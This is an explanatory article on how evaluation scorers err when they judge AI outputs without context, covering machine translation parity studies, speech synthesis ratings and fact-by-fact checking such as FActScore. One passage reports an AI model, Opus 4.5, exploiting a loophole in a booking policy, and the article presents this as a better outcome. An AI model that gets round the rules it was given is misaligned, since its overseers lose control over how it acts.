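# Scoring AI outputs with and without their context

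## What scoring without context means

Evaluating an AI system usually means scoring pieces of its output and combining the results into an overall score. Developers use these scores to compare models, catch regressions after a change, and train the next version. This works well when each piece contains everything needed to judge it. "Paris" is the right answer to "What is the capital of France?" no matter who asks. It works less well when the judgment depends on something outside the piece, such as the paragraph around a sentence, the medical history of the person who asked, or the state of a database that an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) claims to have updated.

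A scorer is whatever assigns the score. It may be a human rater, an automatic metric such as a text match, a test that runs the output as code, or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to score outputs. The unit of scoring is the piece of output that receives one score, anything from a sentence or a single action to a whole document. Scorers either score one output alone (pointwise scoring) or choose the better of two (pairwise scoring). Aggregation is the rule that combines the scores of units into one score for a document, a run or a system, often a plain average. *Scoring*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, likewise separates scoring each raw output from aggregating the scores into metrics. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word "grader" for a scorer.

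Context is anything outside the unit of scoring that can change the correct verdict on it. What counts as context therefore depends on the unit. If a rater scores a whole article instead of one sentence from it, the neighbouring sentences become part of the unit. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots' health and financial advice, calls a scorer context-blind if it lacks the user's circumstances and context-aware if it has them. The terms also apply to other kinds of context. "Context-aware" describes only what the scorer received. A rater can have the full document on screen and still judge the sentence as if it stood alone, so only separate evidence can show that the score reflects the context.

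### Five kinds of context

Context comes from five places, and a single output can depend on several of them at once.

- The same document. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, describe a Chinese news article about a new app. The machine translation gave the app three names in six sentences: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice the inconsistency.
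- The user and the request. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, use the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits many people, but not someone with hypertension.
- The earlier conversation or run. "Yes, go ahead and delete it" is good advice or a disaster depending on which file the user named three messages before.
- The environment, such as a codebase, a file system or a database. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", and what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.
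- Other outputs. A short story about a lighthouse keeper may be perfectly good. If a system answers fifty separate requests for a story with fifty lighthouse keepers, it has a fault that no single story shows.

Scorers often lack context because of a default setting. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, Inspect's ready-made AI judge for questions and answers receives the original input but not the chat history, unless the developer includes it. This makes no difference for a one-question test, but in a long conversation the judge doesn't receive most of what the final answer responds to.

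### What a blind scorer can recover

Write q(x, c) for the true quality of output x in context c. On a pass-or-fail scale, q is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. A blind scorer sees x and not c, so it must give the same score s(x) in every context. Let q̄(x) be the average of q(x, c) over the contexts in which x occurs. For a given x, the scorer's mean squared error then splits into two parts:

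E[(s(x) − q(x, c))²] = (s(x) − q̄(x))² + Var[q(x, c)]

(The cross term drops out because q(x, c) − q̄(x) averages to zero.) The scorer controls only the squared gap between s(x) and q̄(x), which it can close by giving q̄(x) as its score. The variance measures how much the quality of the same output changes from context to context, so studying the output more closely cannot reduce it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the same result for models that learn from human feedback. They use the term hidden context for information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model, and they show that a least-squares fit converges on the average over hidden contexts. They also estimate how large the unrecoverable part can be, using data from raters who compared chatbot responses, half of the time for helpfulness and half for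 harmlessness. When they trained a model on one half alone, hidden context accounted for an estimated 11% of the variance in quality for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. When they merged the halves and removed the record of which instruction each rater had followed, the share rose to 47%. A second version of their model gave higher shares in all three cases, from 37% to 59%, so the levels depend on the method, but the merged data had the highest share in both versions.

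Pairwise comparisons made without context can fail to identify which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard way of learning from comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. In their proof that this can go wrong, option a is worth 0 in every context, while option b is worth 3 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. Option b is better, with an average of 1. If b's values are instead 1 and −3, its average is −1 and it is worse than a. Yet b wins exactly half of the comparisons in both cases, so even an unlimited number of comparisons could not distinguish them. The comparisons show which option wins but not by how much, which matters most when a minority has a great deal at stake. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly wealthy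 users to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, however, comparisons and averages generally produce the same ranking.

### The tablets example

Real scorers often fall short even of the average, because they silently assume one usual context. In an invented example, 100 people ask a health assistant whether they can take more of a painkiller. "You can take two more tablets now" is the right reply to 80 of them, but the other 20 took their last dose too recently. System A gives this reply to everyone, while System B gives it only to the 80 and tells the other 20 to wait.

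A scorer who sees only the reply and imagines the usual patient passes it every time, so both systems score 100% on that reply. But when system A gives that reply it is right 80% of the time, while system B is right 100% of the time.

The formula shows how much of the error was avoidable. For system A's replies, the average quality is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A scorer who gives each reply 0.8 has a squared error of 0.16, the minimum. A scorer who gives each reply 1 has an error of 0.20, and the extra 0.04 comes from assuming the usual case. But if the form allows only "pass" or "fail", passing every reply is sensible because it is correct four times in five. A blind scorer can score reasonably and still be unable to tell the systems apart.

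The ideal blind score would not separate the two systems either. Of their 180 tablet replies combined, 160 are right, so the best blind score for each is about 0.89, which is too high for system A and too low for system B. The scorer could do better only with information about when each system gives the reply, which is context.

The scorer also wrongly fails system B's other 20 replies, because "wait until this evening" looks needlessly cautious to someone picturing the usual patient. Over all 100 questions, system A now scores 100% and system B 80%, when the true figures are 80% for A and 100% for B.

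### Three errors

Scoring without context produces three kinds of error, all present in the example: it misses faults (the 20 unsafe replies that pass), finds faults that aren't there (the 20 correct warnings that fail), and ranks systems wrongly. All three have occurred in real evaluations.

Kempermann and colleagues measured a case in which scoring without context missed faults. They collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an AI judge rate its safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. Without a profile, the advice averaged about 5, or "safe". The same advice scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and between 5 and 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, so the blind score was slightly too strict for the latter group. The researchers say the blind judge fell back on an implicit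 "average user", but this default was partly built in because their instructions asked it to rate for a generic user. They also did not validate either set of scores against human experts. The direction of the gap is more credible than its exact size because it was the same across all three models and both subject areas.

Anthropic's guide gives two examples of scoring that wrongly finds fault. In the first, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the booking policy. The benchmark recorded a failure, although Anthropic says the user got a better result. In the second, an audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench showed that tests could look for a script at a specific file path when the task description hadn't named one, so an agent that saved a working script elsewhere would fail.

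Scoring outputs without their context doesn't change the ranking of systems if it inflates every score by the same amount. The ranking can go wrong when systems differ in how well they fit their outputs to the context, which is often what separates a good system from a mediocre one. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by writing plausible background for 1,881 vague questions, in the form of follow-up questions and answers, and showing it to some judges and not to others. On identical responses, AI judges without the background preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With the background, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. Human raters, who saw a sample of 100 questions, preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash both without the background (49% to 40%) and with it (51% to 41%). The AI judges' ranking therefore depended on whether they saw the background, but it is unclear whether their ranking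 without it was wrong.

Such errors could be common. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions from five datasets that developers use for benchmarking. It labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective, and 18% incomplete, meaning that essential information was missing (a question could have several labels). Three language models agreed that a little over half of the questions needed more context. These labels came from models, not from users explaining what they meant, but even if the true figure were much lower, a scorer without context still couldn't properly judge the answers to many questions.

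### Why more ratings do not help

The natural response to an unreliable score is to collect more of them. This works against noise, the part of the error that varies at random from one rating to the next. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write out what happens when a benchmark has n scenarios, the system produces m outputs for each, and K judges from a panel of size P score every output. The variance of the final average is

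σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(output)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

Adding scenarios shrinks the first three terms. The last term arises because some judges are stricter than others. It shrinks only as more of the panel takes part, and it reaches zero when everyone does. As Zhu and colleagues state explicitly, an error that all the judges share appears nowhere in the formula, because it is part of the average that the formula treats as the truth. On a benchmark of 80 questions, their method of rotating judges across scenarios chose a different top model from the full panel 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. This shows closer agreement with the panel, which may itself be wrong.

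Missing context causes this kind of shared error when every judge sees the same output alone and imagines the same usual case. If a thousand raters scored the tablets reply this way, they would produce a wrong score of 100% with a very small margin of error.

AI judges also share other biases, so adding more judges can help very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between votes at 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. When K votes have an equal correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K times that of a single vote, and this factor never falls below ρ, however large K is. An unlimited jury is therefore equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) finds that when judges compare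 systems, they tend to disagree with human voters on the same items, and a majority of five does no better than the best single judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that pooling several judges or reversing the order of the options addresses variation among judges but not the biases they share.

Removing a shared bias requires information from outside the panel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a calibration set with human labels can be used to estimate and correct an AI judge's bias. This corrects for missing context only if the people who wrote the labels had that context. Even then, the blind judge's verdicts may add little to the labels. In the tablets example, the judge passes right and wrong replies alike, so all the information about which are right comes from the labels.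 A correction estimated on system A's replies would also be wrong for system B's.

### Why isolated scoring became standard

Scoring units in isolation has advantages. Läubli and colleagues give two for machine translation, where raters mostly judged single sentences in random order. It costs less, because a rater who must read a whole document to produce one score produces fewer scores for the money. It also improved experimental validity. The leading systems of the time translated each sentence without using the rest of the document, so any coherence between their sentences was due to chance, and a rater who rewarded it would distort the comparison. This second reason no longer holds when the comparison includes human translators, because they do use the whole document. Läubli and colleagues found that raters judging accuracy clearly preferred the human translations only when they saw whole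 documents.

Isolated units are also easy to score in parallel because no score has to wait for another. An evaluation can spread thousands of units over many raters or machines. Anthropic lists speed and low cost among the strengths of code-based scorers, and Inspect has a "cascade" that runs cheap scorers first and uses an expensive one only for outputs the cheap ones have not passed. UK AISI's condition for using the cascade is that the cheap scorers must not pass wrong outputs. A check without context can easily violate this condition if it runs first, and the more careful scorer then never runs on the wrong output.

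The remaining reason is independence, since human raters carry impressions over from one item to the next. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after several highly subjective texts in a row, felt inclined to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they would otherwise have received. The study did not test this impression, but it cites earlier work that found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Shuffling the items and scoring each one separately keeps such effects from building up in one direction. This is a good reason to separate an item from the unrelated ones before it in the queue, but not to separate a sentence from its document or a reply from its conversation. An evaluator can shuffle the queue and still keep each item's context attached.

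## Sentences scored outside their document

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Two other groups re-examined the claim that year using the translations Microsoft had released, and both disputed it. All three teams scored the same machine output against the same professional translation, so their conclusions must have differed because of the articles they selected, the raters they used, or how they presented the text.

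### Microsoft's claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set. The test set was 2,001 Chinese sentences from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. Google's public system averaged 54.1.

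Hassan and colleagues ran the rating campaign three times on one sample of sentences and once on each of three others. They had three people score every item and planted damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. The best system and the professional translation tied in every round, but the raters always saw sentences in isolation. Hassan and colleagues warned that parity did not mean an absence of errors and might not extend to other languages or subjects.

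The definition of parity adds to the problem because it counts the lack of a significant difference as success. Anything that makes raters less sensitive therefore makes a finding of parity more likely. A format that hides a type of error machines make more often than people do also improves the machine's scores relative to the human's.

### The same translations, read as articles

Läubli and colleagues varied the unit of scoring, either an isolated sentence or a whole article, and the question raters answered. For adequacy, raters saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. For fluency, they saw only the two translations and chose the better English. Raters could also declare a tie. They were professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Four answered each question, and each rated both sentences and articles.

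The material consisted of 55 articles and two sets of 120 sentences, all from news that originated in Chinese. Five of the articles and 16 sentences in each set were decoys, in which the researchers had shuffled most of the words of one translation. The real items gave these results:

| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 (50%) | 19 (9%) | 86 (41%) | p = .244 |
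| Adequacy | Article | 74 (37%) | 22 (11%) | 104 (52%) | p < .05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 (32%) | 36 (17%) | 106 (51%) | p < .01 |
| Fluency | Article | 44 (22%) | 57 (29%) | 99 (50%) | p < .001 |

When raters judged the adequacy of single sentences, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons that were not ties, which is compatible with chance and agrees with Microsoft's result. When they judged whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of the 178 comparisons that were not ties. On fluency, raters preferred the human version in both formats. The machine's share of fluency wins was also lower for whole articles, by ten percentage points, but those points went to ties.

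The raters often disagreed. On adequacy, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13 for articles and 0.14 for sentences. On fluency, it was 0.32 for articles and 0.13 for sentences. Values near 0.3 are typical for this kind of ranking. Läubli and colleagues had not told raters how serious each kind of error was, and raters differed widely in how often they declared ties. On adequacy, one declared none in 50 articles and another declared 15. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since raters missed only 1 of 40 decoy articles and 5 of 128 decoy sentences.

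The sentence totals for adequacy come from only two of the four raters, which weakens the comparison. The researchers discarded the other two raters' sentence scores because those raters had already read some of the sentences in full articles. For the remaining two, the machine's share still fell from 50% on sentences to 36% on articles, and the human share rose from 41% to 49%, so the shift is not only a result of comparing different people. But these two raters' preference for the human articles is not statistically significant by itself.

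Two results can also barely differ even when one is significant and the other is not. Here the human version won 46% of decided sentence comparisons and 58% of decided article comparisons. A direct test of that gap gives a p-value of about .01, assuming the judgements are independent. But a handful of people made the judgements, often rating the same items, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent.

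Finally, an article gives raters more material as well as more context. The articles averaged about eight sentences. If one translation were slightly better in each sentence, raters would notice the difference more reliably over eight sentences than over one, even if no error depended on the surrounding text. This could explain part of the fluency result, but it fits the adequacy result poorly, because raters of single sentences leaned towards the machine on adequacy.

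### Source texts and raters

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found two other reasons for the tie. One was that only half of the test set was originally written in Chinese. The rest was English news that WMT had translated into Chinese and Microsoft's system then translated back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and therefore easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal length, the Chinese originals contained 13% more distinct words than the translated half.

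Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the Microsoft, Google and human translations of sentences from 49 articles. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into a score for each of the three. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's (1.94 to 1.20). On sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's scored higher (1.06 to 0.77), but the difference was not significant. The professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead on the Chinese originals, while the researchers put it only 0.38 ahead. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25, against 0.13 for the researchers).

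All five raters read the sentences in order and could see the Chinese sentences on either side, so this experiment can't measure the effect of context. But Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings, which crowd workers had given to isolated sentences. When they modelled only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better (p < .05). The ratings made without context therefore contained evidence against parity, but the translated half of the test set had hidden it.

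So missing context is only part of the explanation. Läubli and colleagues used Chinese originals and professional raters throughout, so neither of Toral's causes can explain why their sentence and article results differed. But raters of isolated sentences could detect a human advantage, given suitable texts and enough ratings. Läubli's sentence test had 189 decided comparisons, and the human version needed about 109 wins to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a modest lead.

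Reading the whole article favours human translators only if their translation is good. Members of both groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which added a second professional translation, heavily edited for fluent English. Against this version, the machine did no worse on adequacy when raters saw whole articles. Raters preferred the machine in 35% of comparisons for sentences and 41% for articles, while their preference for the human translation rose from 47% to 50% and ties became rarer. The editing had removed content. Words that carried meaning were missing from 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first human translation.

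The 2020 paper recommends evaluating whole documents, which is the only one of its five recommendations that concerns context. The other four are to use professional translators as raters, score fluency as well as adequacy, avoid heavily editing the human translations for fluency, and use texts originally written in the source language.

WMT adopted two of these changes in 2019: it used only original source texts and let raters see the document. Its raters had scored an English–Czech system above the human translation in 2018, but in 2019 they scored the human translation significantly above the same system. The gap in standardised scores was 11–22% when raters scored segments (single sentences or short paragraphs) alone, 24% when they scored segments with the document available, and 39% when they gave one score to the whole document. Most of the increase therefore came with scoring whole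 documents instead of segments, rather than with showing raters the context, although this is only one pair of translations in one language direction. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined further claims from the 2019 campaign.

### Errors that need other sentences

Inconsistent names are the clearest case. For the app with three names, the human translator wrote "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. In another article, the Microsoft system called one event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, in the next sentence, the "Python Cultural Festival". A rater who can read the Chinese might notice that the second name is wrong, but a fluency rater who sees only the second sentence has no reason to suspect an error.

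Pronouns are hard to translate when the source language leaves out information that the target language requires. Chinese often omits subjects and possessives, so a translator into English has to work out who is meant from the rest of the article. In a story about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, the Microsoft system wrote "his family" and later wrote that Zhang rarely mentioned "their hard work". A rater who doesn't know that Zhang is a woman can see that "their hard work" is odd, but "his family" looks fine.

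A rater who compares a single translated sentence with its source can notice a dropped word but can't always tell whether it matters. The heavily edited human translation left out "recently" from a sentence about meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning. Anyone comparing the English sentence with the Chinese can see the omission, but a fluency rater can't. Whether it matters depends on whether another sentence gives the date.

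The right sense of a word can also depend on context outside the sentence. "The coach left early" has two translations in any language with separate words for a trainer and a bus, and both read well alone. Other wrong words are noticeable within the sentence, as when the Microsoft system wrote that the introduction of the sweet potato "has three main lines" where the Chinese meant routes. Connectives such as "however" and "therefore" depend on the preceding sentence. Läubli and colleagues noticed that the human translator chose them better, but did not count them.

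Errors of these kinds make up a small part of the machine's recorded disadvantage. For the 2020 paper, one bilingual author went through 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and recorded which types of error each sentence contained. The total was 237 for the machine and 129 for the first human translation. Wrong words accounted for 34 of the 108 difference, missing words for 19, word order for 16 and names for 14. Errors that appear only in a wider context accounted for 6 (12 sentences for the machine against 6 for the human, not a significant difference).

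That last figure underestimates what isolated scoring misses, because it excludes inconsistent names and because the author judged every sentence with the document in view. Even so, the counts suggest that many of the machine's errors were visible within a single sentence and that sentence raters overlooked them or did not penalize them. This supports Toral's point about expertise as much as the case for context.

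### How often sentences depend on earlier ones

*Discourse Dependency* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) measures how far back in a document a reader must look to identify the people, places and organisations in a segment. A name's first mention scores 0. A repeated name in sentence i, first mentioned in sentence j, scores i − j. A pronoun in sentence i that refers to a name in sentence k scores (i − k) plus the score of that name. Suppose the fifth sentence of a story is "She offered him coffee", where "she" is a manager introduced in sentence 3 and "him" is John, who is named in sentences 1 and 4. "She" scores 2. "Him" scores 1 for the distance back to sentence 4, plus 3 for the distance from there to John's first mention, for a total of 4. A segment takes the highest score it contains, so this one scores 4.

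Kim and colleagues applied this to 849 English segments from a recent WMT test set. They found that 44.5% scored zero, but the share varied greatly by type of text:

| Text type | Segments | Scoring zero | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 206 | 13.1% | 52.8 |
| News | 149 | 28.9% | 9.7 |
| Social media | 494 | 62.3% | 3.8 |

A quarter of all segments scored 15 or more. The method counts only names and pronouns, so a segment that scores zero may still contain a connective or an ambiguous word that depends on context. When Kim and colleagues compared their scores with manual annotations of 80 other documents, the scores were too low for 86% of segments and too high for under 1%.

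A high score shows only in a limited sense that a segment requires distant context, though the paper treats it as proof. A segment that repeats "London" after 100 sentences scores 100, yet a translator is unlikely to get the word wrong. The scores show how many segments have a link to earlier text, and thus an opportunity for error, but not how many errors a context-blind scorer would miss.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rank Korean translations that language models or professionals had corrected. For segments scoring 15 or more, raters preferred the professional's version to the version from models given the five preceding segments, by 0.35 on a four-point scale. Below 15, the gap was 0.05 and not significant. The automatic metric xCOMET showed no difference even for the high-scoring segments. However, the raters saw only the neighbouring text, so they could not always have checked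 a first mention 15 sentences back. High scores are also concentrated in fiction, where professionals may have other advantages.

### A check from synthetic speech

Synthetic speech allows a comparison without a second language. A sentence can sound natural alone but have the wrong emphasis for its place in a paragraph. For *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019), Google had crowd workers rate the same synthetic news readings in three formats: as isolated sentences, as whole paragraphs, and as sentences that followed the preceding part of the paragraph. The readings covered 103 paragraphs, which averaged three sentences each. Each item received eight ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

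The average score of a paragraph's sentences, rated in isolation, only weakly predicted the score of the whole paragraph. The correlation was 0.296, so the average accounted for about 9% of the variation in paragraph scores. Using the best sentence's score instead raised this to 12%, and using the worst sentence's score lowered it to about 5%. Clark and colleagues also tried weighting each sentence by its position, but this predicted paragraph scores significantly only for three-sentence paragraphs, where it accounted for 27% of the variation.

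Some of this weakness is noise, because random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of sentence scores × reliability of paragraph scores)

If sentence scores and paragraph scores each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Low reliability is plausible here because one synthetic voice read all the news and the paragraphs may have differed little in quality. In practice, sentence scores are still a poor way to predict paragraph scores, but the low correlation overstates how much a paragraph's quality depends on how its sentences fit together.

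Context moved the scores in a different direction than in translation. In a second test with two-person dialogues, synthetic turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 alone and 4.3 to 4.4 after a synthetic turn by the other speaker. News sentences also scored higher after synthetic speech. The system had produced each sentence independently, so the increase can't have come from adapting to the others. The same news sentences scored lower after a recording of a real person than alone.

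Clark and colleagues conclude that listeners were partly comparing the sentence with the quality of what they had just heard. The question had also changed, from how natural the speech was to how appropriate it was as a continuation. Whole paragraphs scored lower than isolated sentences, perhaps because the worst moment in a longer recording dominates the listener's impression. Clark and colleagues still recommend rating sentences in context, alongside other tests, though their results mean that a score given in context may partly measure the context.

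Later speech studies also use longer material. In *J-MAC* (2022), listeners rated audiobook passages of two to five sentences, giving 3.30 to a method that takes several sentences into account and 3.24 to one that doesn't. In *ContextSpeech* (2023), a context-aware system cut the gap between synthetic paragraphs and human recordings from 0.25 to 0.06 points. Both studies gave the speech system more context but kept the listeners' format the same, so these scores can't show whether rating isolated sentences would have hidden the improvement.

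Other studies change what the scorer receives. *Location, Location* (2021) uses question-and-answer pairs as well as single utterances. The question sets up an expectation about which word the answer should stress. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) uses an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare two spoken versions of a quotation from a story. The judge receives the surrounding text and must infer from it which emotion the speaker should convey.

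## Factual claims checked one at a time

Tests of factual accuracy usually score smaller units than the sentences in translation tests. A chatbot's biography of a real person can mix true and false statements within one sentence, so researchers split the text into short claims, look each one up, and report the share that are true. This method, called decompose-then-verify, shows which statements are wrong, unlike a single verdict on the whole text, but it removes each claim from its context before anyone checks it.

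### From a text to a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method the form that most later work follows. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that carries one piece of information. The method has four steps:

1. Split. A language model rewrites the text as a list of atomic facts. "Ada Lovelace was a mathematician born in London in 1815" becomes one fact about her profession, one about her birthplace and one about her birth year.
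2. Retrieve. A search finds passages that bear on each fact in a source the evaluator trusts, such as Wikipedia.
3. Verify. A person or an AI judge decides whether the passages support the fact.
4. Average. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts.

For a response y with a list of atomic facts A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[C supports a]

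where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines to answer don't count.

Facts are checked individually because a sentence can be too mixed to pass or fail as a whole. In Min and colleagues' data, a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. If each sentence must pass or fail, one with a single wrong date scores zero, the same as one that is wrong throughout. A "partial support" label avoids this, but raters tend to disagree about when to use it. With atomic facts, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. The 2023 systems that Min and colleagues scored did badly, with 42.5% of facts supported for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine.

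Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contain conflicting or overlapping information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three. Equal weight is the hardest to defend, since a wrong cause of death lowers a biography's score no more than a wrong middle name. The weights also depend on how finely the text is split into claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method.

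The human annotators did consider context in one respect. They could mark a fact as irrelevant, sometimes because it depended on an earlier statement that had turned out to be unsupported. Facts marked irrelevant stay in the denominator and lower the score. But no step checks whether the supported facts are true together. The formula therefore also assumes that a text is true if each of its claims is true, which Min and colleagues don't list among their assumptions.

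### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show how this assumption fails. They used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to generate a biography of Dick Hanley, which said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. It supports every fact in the biography, including both dates, so the FActScore is 100%. Yet the biography describes a swimmer who died in his thirties, which is true of neither man.

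The text wrongly implies that all the facts describe one man, and splitting the text into separate facts removes that implication. A more accurate verifier wouldn't help, because the verdict on each fact is already correct.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, restores this information with two extra steps between splitting and verifying. It puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge could take them to be about the same individual. Then it links each group to the person in the knowledge source who fits it best, and checks the group's facts against that person's page alone. If A_{y,i} is group i and C_i* is the page linked to it, the score is

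D-FS(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ_i Σ_{a ∈ A_{y,i}} 1[C_i* supports a]

The same facts can score differently depending on how the text presents them. Suppose a paragraph has ten facts, seven from the swimmer's page and three from the coach's. If it reads as the life of one man, all ten facts form one group, the swimmer is the best match, and the score is 70%. If it clearly describes two men, the facts form two groups and the score is 100%.

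To test models on this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, a set they call AmbigBio. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a model received five retrieved passages, often about several namesakes, and had to write a biography from them. Human annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
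| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |

The two open models lost about 8 to 16 points, and their ranking reversed. Llama had copied more sentences from the passages, which leads to a high FActScore, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people with the same name.

An automatic version of D-FActScore then scored five models on all 500 names. With the standard prompt, the gaps ranged from 1.5 points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for Llama 2 13B. Only Llama 2 13B reached the "over 10%" reported in the paper's abstract, and it did so with a different prompt. The automatic version is lenient. It gave Llama 86.4 on the paragraphs that people had scored at 78.4.

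These models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The scores also don't measure how often a chatbot merges two people in ordinary use, because the names were chosen to produce errors. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the models' age, because a perfect fact-by-fact check will give full marks to any text that merges namesakes this way.

### True events in the wrong order

D-FActScore deals only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that it would still pass a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is false.

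A text can imply a false cause without using a word like "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked Mike, which shifts the blame to Amy.

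Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, MontageLie, out of such summaries. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini break each one into a chronological list of events. They shuffled the list and had the model write a new summary one event at a time, presenting each event as the next thing that happened. The difficulty depends on how much they shuffled:

shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

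Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a degree of 0.1. The easiest false summaries have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest 0.05 to 0.15. In a human check of 200 false summaries, nearly all changed the meaning but left the events themselves intact.

A scorer then rates true and false summaries against the original text. The measure is AUC, the probability that a true summary gets a higher score than a false one, which is 50% for random guessing.

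| Scorer | What it checks | AUC, all levels | AUC, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The most informative comparison is between FActScore and GPT-4o-mini given the whole summary, because both use the same model for checking. Splitting the summary into facts lowered the score by almost 14 points, to chance level.

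DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks both kinds against the source and then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

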